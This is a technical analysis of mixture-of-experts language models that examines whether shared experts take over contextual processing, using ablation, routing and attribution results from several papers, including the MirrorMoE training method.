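The percentages can mislead when the two parts cancel out. If both variances are 6 and the covariance is −5, the total variance is only 2, and each part gets 50% although each has three times the variance of their sum. Reporting both variances and the covariance would be better. Since two layers with identical behaviour can split the computation differently between shared and routed experts, the result would describe a particular trained model, not shared experts in general.

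The routed part then needs to be split further, because it can change in two ways. The router may pick different experts, or the same experts may respond differently to the new hidden state. Running each set of experts on each hidden state separates these effects. Suppose the routed output is a single number, with these invented values:

| | Hidden state from the river text | Hidden state from the loan text |
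|---|---|---|
| Experts picked in the river text | 3 | 5 |
| Experts picked in the loan text | 4 | 8 |

The actual output rises from 3 to 8, a change of 5. Swapping the experts first adds 1, and then changing the hidden state adds 4. In the other order, changing the hidden state adds 2 and swapping the experts adds 3. Averaging the two orders attributes 2 to selection and 3 to the change within the selected experts. The same procedure works for many contexts, because the variance is half the mean squared distance between the outputs in two randomly chosen contexts. For vectors, each part's share is its dot product with the total change.

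Measuring the three shares would help distinguish the competing accounts. A large shared part would support the takeover hypothesis. A large selection part would fit the designers' view, since an expert with one fixed job contributes to contextual processing mainly by running in some contexts and not others. A large change within the selected experts would be more compatible with context-dependent functions, although an expert can vary its output and still do one job. None of the experiments below measured these shares, but several are relevant to the takeover hypothesis.

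### A matched pair of models

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, trained small models that differ mainly in their use of shared experts. Each model in the main pair has 498 million parameters, 121 million of them active, and 12 MoE layers with 66 small experts each. In each layer, eight experts run on each token. In one model, two of the eight are shared and the router picks six of the other 64, while in the second model the router picks all eight. Each model trained on about 7.6 billion tokens of web text.

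The models aren't perfectly matched. The training software requires the routed experts to divide evenly between processors, so the researchers used different numbers of processors and different batch sizes, but kept the total number of training tokens about the same. These differences are minor compared with those between, say, DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral.

They first set the output of one expert at a time to zero, in versions of the models saved at 20%, 50% and 100% of training. Removing a shared expert increased perplexity far more than removing a routed one at all three stages. Some of this difference is inevitable, because the shared expert runs on every token. If every expert mattered equally on the tokens it processed, removing a shared expert would still raise the average loss

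$$\frac{64}{6} \approx 10.7$$

times as much as removing a typical routed one.

Li, Ma and colleagues next replaced the router with random selection, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this did much less harm to the model with shared experts. They conclude that the shared experts account for so much of these layers' output that it hardly matters which routed experts run.

In the model without shared experts, the harm from random selection grew steadily during training, as expected if the experts were becoming more distinct and the router more important. In the model with shared experts, it grew little between 20% and 50% of training. The paper describes this as slower routing specialisation. But the test measures how much the predictions depend on the router, which can stay low even while the routed experts become more distinct, if they contribute little to the output.

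The researchers also measured what the paper calls expert variance. They ran one routed expert at a time at full weight, along with any shared experts, and compared the layer's output with its normal output. They then divided the squared distance between the two outputs by the squared length of the normal output. The average over all routed experts was lower in every layer when the model had shared experts.

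For router variance, they drew 256 sets of experts for each token at random, using the router's own probabilities, and compared the resulting outputs $\mathbf{f}_m$ with their mean $\bar{\mathbf{f}}$:

$$\text{RouterVar} = \frac{1}{256} \sum_{m=1}^{256} \frac{\lVert \mathbf{f}_m - \bar{\mathbf{f}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{f}} \rVert^2}.$$

Shared experts reduced this by roughly a factor of ten. The pattern was similar when the researchers made the selection more or less random.

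### What a constant vector would do to these results

Both variances measure variation across experts for a fixed hidden state, whereas the takeover hypothesis concerns a fixed token whose hidden state changes with its context. A model could have a low router variance even if its shared experts did no contextual processing.

Suppose that, without shared experts, the sampled outputs have a mean with a squared length of 1 and a spread of 1 around it. The router variance is 1. Now add a shared expert that outputs the same vector for every token in every text, at right angles to that mean and with a squared length of 9. The router variance becomes

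$$\frac{1}{1 + 9} = 0.1,$$

a tenfold reduction. Yet the routed experts are still responsible for all of the variation with context. Removing the shared expert could still do great damage.

The random-routing result is harder to explain in this way. If the shared output were constant, random selection would disrupt everything in the layer that depends on the token. The small increase in perplexity therefore suggests that, in the early and middle layers, either the shared experts do much of the token-dependent computation or there is little of it. The result doesn't show that the shared experts use context, because a shared expert that added one vector for every "bank" and another for every "river" would also make the layer robust to random routing.

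A model without a shared expert can also withstand such a test. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of the eight active experts in a single layer of OLMoE, starting with those with the highest gate weights. In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing all seven raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, or perplexity by less than 9%. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431. Attention and the other layers can evidently compensate for much of the effect of removing experts from a single layer.

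The way the experts are weighted also exaggerates the shared experts' dominance. Like the original DeepSeekMoE, Li, Ma and colleagues weight the routed experts by their softmax gate values without rescaling them, while the shared experts have a weight of 1. Their expert variance is especially sensitive to this because it compares an expert at full weight with an output made with much smaller weights.

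Suppose that every expert's output has length 1, that the outputs are unrelated, and that each selected routed expert has a gate weight of 0.05. Without shared experts, the normal output has a squared length of $8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.02$. A single expert at full weight differs from it by about 1, so the expert variance is about 50. With two shared experts, the squared length is about 2 and the expert variance about 0.5. Shared experts would therefore lower the expert variance a hundredfold even in an untrained model. If the gate weights added up to one, as in DeepSeek-V3, shared experts would lower it only from about 9 to about 0.5.

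Training can change this, and gate weights are also a poor guide to how much each expert contributes. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that the weights fall gradually from the first-ranked expert to the eighth, but that a few experts contribute most of any one feature of the model's activity. It is therefore safest to apply the results from Li, Ma and colleagues only to models with unscaled gates.

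### When more active experts stop helping

Li, Ma and colleagues also trained models at four sizes with 6, 8 or 10 active experts, counting the shared ones. The table shows how much perplexity fell when the number rose from 6 to 10.

| Total parameters | Gain without shared experts | Gain with two shared experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.23 | 0.29 |
| 498 million | 1.32 | −0.03 |
| 625 million | 1.08 | 0.58 |
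| 2.4 billion | 0.87 | −0.03 |

The gains without shared experts are substantial, at roughly 4% of the perplexity in both the smallest and the largest models. With shared experts, two of the four gains disappear, though the changes of −0.03 are too small to show that extra experts did harm. Shared experts helped when 6 experts were active, but this advantage shrank or disappeared as more were activated.

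Diminishing returns can't easily explain the difference. With two shared experts, going from 4 to 8 routed experts adds the ones ranked fifth to eighth for a token. Without shared experts, the added experts are ranked seventh to tenth, so they should help less, but they help more.

The takeover hypothesis offers one explanation, that additional routed experts have little to add because the shared experts already do most of the useful processing. Li, Ma and colleagues propose another, which they call an exploration dilemma. A layer with many small experts has billions of possible selections, and training has to find good ones. When the shared experts dominate the output, different selections give similar outputs, which makes good selections hard to distinguish from bad ones during training. On this account, the routed experts could contribute more, but the model doesn't learn how to use them.

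Their remedy, MirrorMoE, changes how the router picks experts during training. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector of raw router scores, it selects the experts with the highest values of

$$(1-\rho)\,\text{Softmax}(\mathbf{z}) + \rho\,\text{Softmax}(-\mathbf{z}).$$

The second term favours the worst matches, so some of the active places go to experts with very low scores. The gate weights still come from the ordinary softmax, so these experts contribute almost nothing and the token in effect uses fewer experts. If the scores are nearly equal, the selection does not change. The value of $\rho$ falls from 0.4 to 0 during training, so the finished model uses a normal router.

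With shared experts and 8 active experts, MirrorMoE reduced perplexity from 54.78 to 51.77 in the smallest model and from 21.17 to 20.50 in the largest. Increasing the number of active experts again helped consistently. In similar models without shared experts, the method made almost no difference except at the smallest size, where perplexity fell from 52.01 to 51.23. This supports the view that shared experts make the router harder to train.

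The details of the diagnosis are less certain. The most direct way to explore more is to select experts at random during training, but this raised the smallest model's perplexity to 55.74. Starting with four active experts and gradually increasing to eight gave 54.91 or 54.19, depending on the schedule, so reducing the number of selections doesn't explain MirrorMoE's gain by itself either. The models trained on at most 12.8 billion tokens, and longer training might let the router find good selections without help. Still, a change in training recovers some of the lost benefit, which suggests that the routed experts' small role isn't entirely due to the shared experts having already done the work.

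### Why blocking experts gives conflicting results

DeepSeek's masking test seems to contradict these findings. In that test, Dai and colleagues found that their model with a shared expert was more sensitive to losing its best-matching routed experts, whereas Li, Ma and colleagues found that their model with shared experts was less sensitive to random routing.

DeepSeek's comparison model, GShard×1.5, differed in expert size as well as in sharing, whereas Li, Ma and colleagues kept expert size constant. Both results can be true if small experts are harder to replace and shared experts reduce the model's dependence on the router. In DeepSeek's test, the effect of expert size would then have outweighed that of sharing.

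The interventions differ too. DeepSeek's masking left each token with its next-best experts, apparently in every layer at once. Random routing in a single layer usually sends a token to poorly matched experts, while the other layers work normally. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a third kind of intervention in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*. They gave models prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of", covering 12 kinds of relation. For each relation, they found the 100 neurons that most increased the probability of the correct answer, ranked the routed experts by how many of these neurons they contained, and blocked the top ten. They scored answers by mean reciprocal rank, in which a correct answer counts 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

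The abstract reports a 43% drop on geographic tasks for Qwen1.5-MoE and a 76% drop for OLMoE, and attributes Qwen's resilience to its shared expert. But the paper's results do not support the 76% figure. OLMoE's score on capital cities fell from 1.00 to 0.76, a drop of 24%, so the abstract appears to give the remaining score as the loss.

| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
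| Country and capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Country and language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Person and birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| Word and last letter | 0.27 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.95 → 0.68 |
| Average of all 12 relations | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.78 |

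Qwen1.5-MoE, which has a shared expert, lost more than OLMoE on capital cities. But across the 12 relations, OLMoE lost more on seven and Qwen1.5-MoE on two, and neither lost anything on the other three. Qwen1.5-MoE was more robust on average, as the abstract claims.

Qwen1.5-MoE's shared expert is a likely reason it withstood the blocking better than OLMoE, but not the only one. About 75 of its 100 most important neurons were in shared experts, which the researchers left running, so the blocking could affect at most the other 25 or so. In OLMoE, all 100 were in routed experts. Ten blocked experts are also a smaller fraction of Qwen1.5-MoE's routed experts, since it has 1,440 across 24 layers and OLMoE has 1,024 across 16. Mixtral was the most robust of the three, even though it has no shared expert and only 256 routed ones. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to its denser routing, in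 which a quarter of the experts run on each token, and they share Xue and colleagues' suspicion that its experts began as copies of one network.

### What the routed experts still do in Qwen1.5-MoE

Another result in the same paper is much harder to reconcile with the takeover hypothesis. Li, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE with only some of its experts and checked how often the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely words.

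| Active experts | Correct answer in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Shared expert only | 3% |
| Best-ranked routed expert only | 0% |
| Shared expert and second-ranked routed expert | 4% |
| Shared expert and best-ranked routed expert | 82% |
| Shared expert and all four routed experts | 85% |

The shared expert is as wide as the four routed experts combined, but on its own it is almost useless for this task. Adding the top-ranked routed expert restores nearly all of the model's performance, but adding the second-ranked one instead does not. The routed experts therefore do more than make small corrections. The model never trained with so few experts, which may account for some of the failure, and the second-ranked expert also has a smaller gate weight. However, these effects are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 4% and 82%.

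The result is less decisive about context. The last word of the prompt is "of" whichever country it mentions, so producing "Ottawa" there requires contextual processing somewhere in the model. A routed expert might supply "Ottawa" at the word "of", after attention has brought in information about Canada. Or it might add facts about Canada at the word "Canada", which attention later carries forward. In the second case, the routed expert's contribution could be the same in every text that mentions Canada, as the takeover hypothesis allows. Blocking the routed experts only at the last word would help distinguish these possibilities.

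Another experiment suggests that attention affects the answer partly by changing which routed experts run, even in a model with a very wide shared expert. Li, Wang and colleagues switched off one attention head, a component that gathers information from other tokens, in layer 19. This reduced the average gate weight of the top four experts by 54% and the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. Forcing a particular expert in layer 20 to run brought the score back to 85% of its original value. That expert was among the five most important for capitals, languages and birthplaces, so its function may be fairly broad.

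Li, Wang and colleagues interpret their results as showing that shared experts do basic processing, such as recognising that Canada is a country, while routed experts do refinement, such as linking Canada to Ottawa. Their neuron counts fit this interpretation poorly. Shared experts make up half of the active width but contain three quarters of the 100 neurons that most directly promote the answer. These neurons also differ by task, and the overlap between questions about capitals and questions about languages is typically less than 5%. If the shared expert mainly recognised countries, it should use many of the same neurons for both.

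The low overlap is some evidence that the shared expert works differently in different contexts. It isn't conclusive, because the prompts for the two relations use different words and call for different kinds of answer. A stricter comparison would end both sets of prompts with the same word and measure how much the shared expert's output changes.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that, in models with shared experts, responsibility for a task concentrates in the shared ones, while models without them spread it over more experts. The paper reports that different tasks rely on many of the same experts as a result. This overlap is partly due to the architecture, since a shared expert is active in every task, and it doesn't show whether the expert does the same thing in each.

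### Why OLMoE has no shared expert and Qwen restored one

Developers' own tests give little sign that shared experts greatly change what a model can do. The *OLMoE* paper (2024) compares a layer that runs 4 of 32 routed experts with one that has a shared expert and runs 3 of 31 routed ones. The two models had the same total and active parameter counts and used the same amount of computation. They performed similarly, but the one with the shared expert was slightly worse.

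The paper attributes this to lost flexibility, because the number of possible expert combinations per layer falls from 35,960 to 4,495. Sharing an expert cut the number by the same proportion, seven eighths, in DeepSeek's test model, so the reduction alone can't explain why the two teams reached different conclusions about sharing. The developers left shared experts out of OLMoE, although they still see merit in having some experts run more often than others, or even always.

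This small difference in performance is also compatible with the shared expert taking over contextual processing, because the routed experts might do that work just as well if there were no shared expert.

Alibaba used a shared expert in Qwen1.5-MoE, dropped it in Qwen3 and restored it in Qwen3-Next, which appeared in September 2025 according to The Decoder (2025). Li connects the removal with load balancing over large batches. *Demons in the Detail* (2025), which Alibaba cites for this method, found that experts hardly specialised by domain when the balance loss covered only a few texts at a time. When it covered the whole batch, many experts ran on more than 20% of the tokens in mathematical text. The scope of balancing can thus clearly affect how experts are selected by domain, even if the shared experts stay the same.

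Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, says only that using 512 experts, with 10 routed and one shared active, is a way of "maximizing resource usage without hurting performance". It doesn't claim that the shared expert absorbs common knowledge or makes the routed experts more specialised. It also doesn't test the shared expert alone, because Qwen3-Next increased the total number of experts from 128 to 512 and the active routed experts from 8 to 10 at the same time. Alibaba has since kept the same numbers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, according to SemiAnalysis, which cites the model's documentation.

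The shared expert provides half of the active width in Qwen1.5-MoE and a quarter in the models of Li, Ma and colleagues, but only one eleventh in the newer Qwen3-Next, if it is as wide as a routed expert there. Results from the first two may therefore overstate how much contextual processing the shared expert does in newer designs. *Beyond Benchmarks* finds that Qwen3-Next has the lowest proportion of experts important to its tasks among the models it compares, and attributes this to the model's small share of shared experts.
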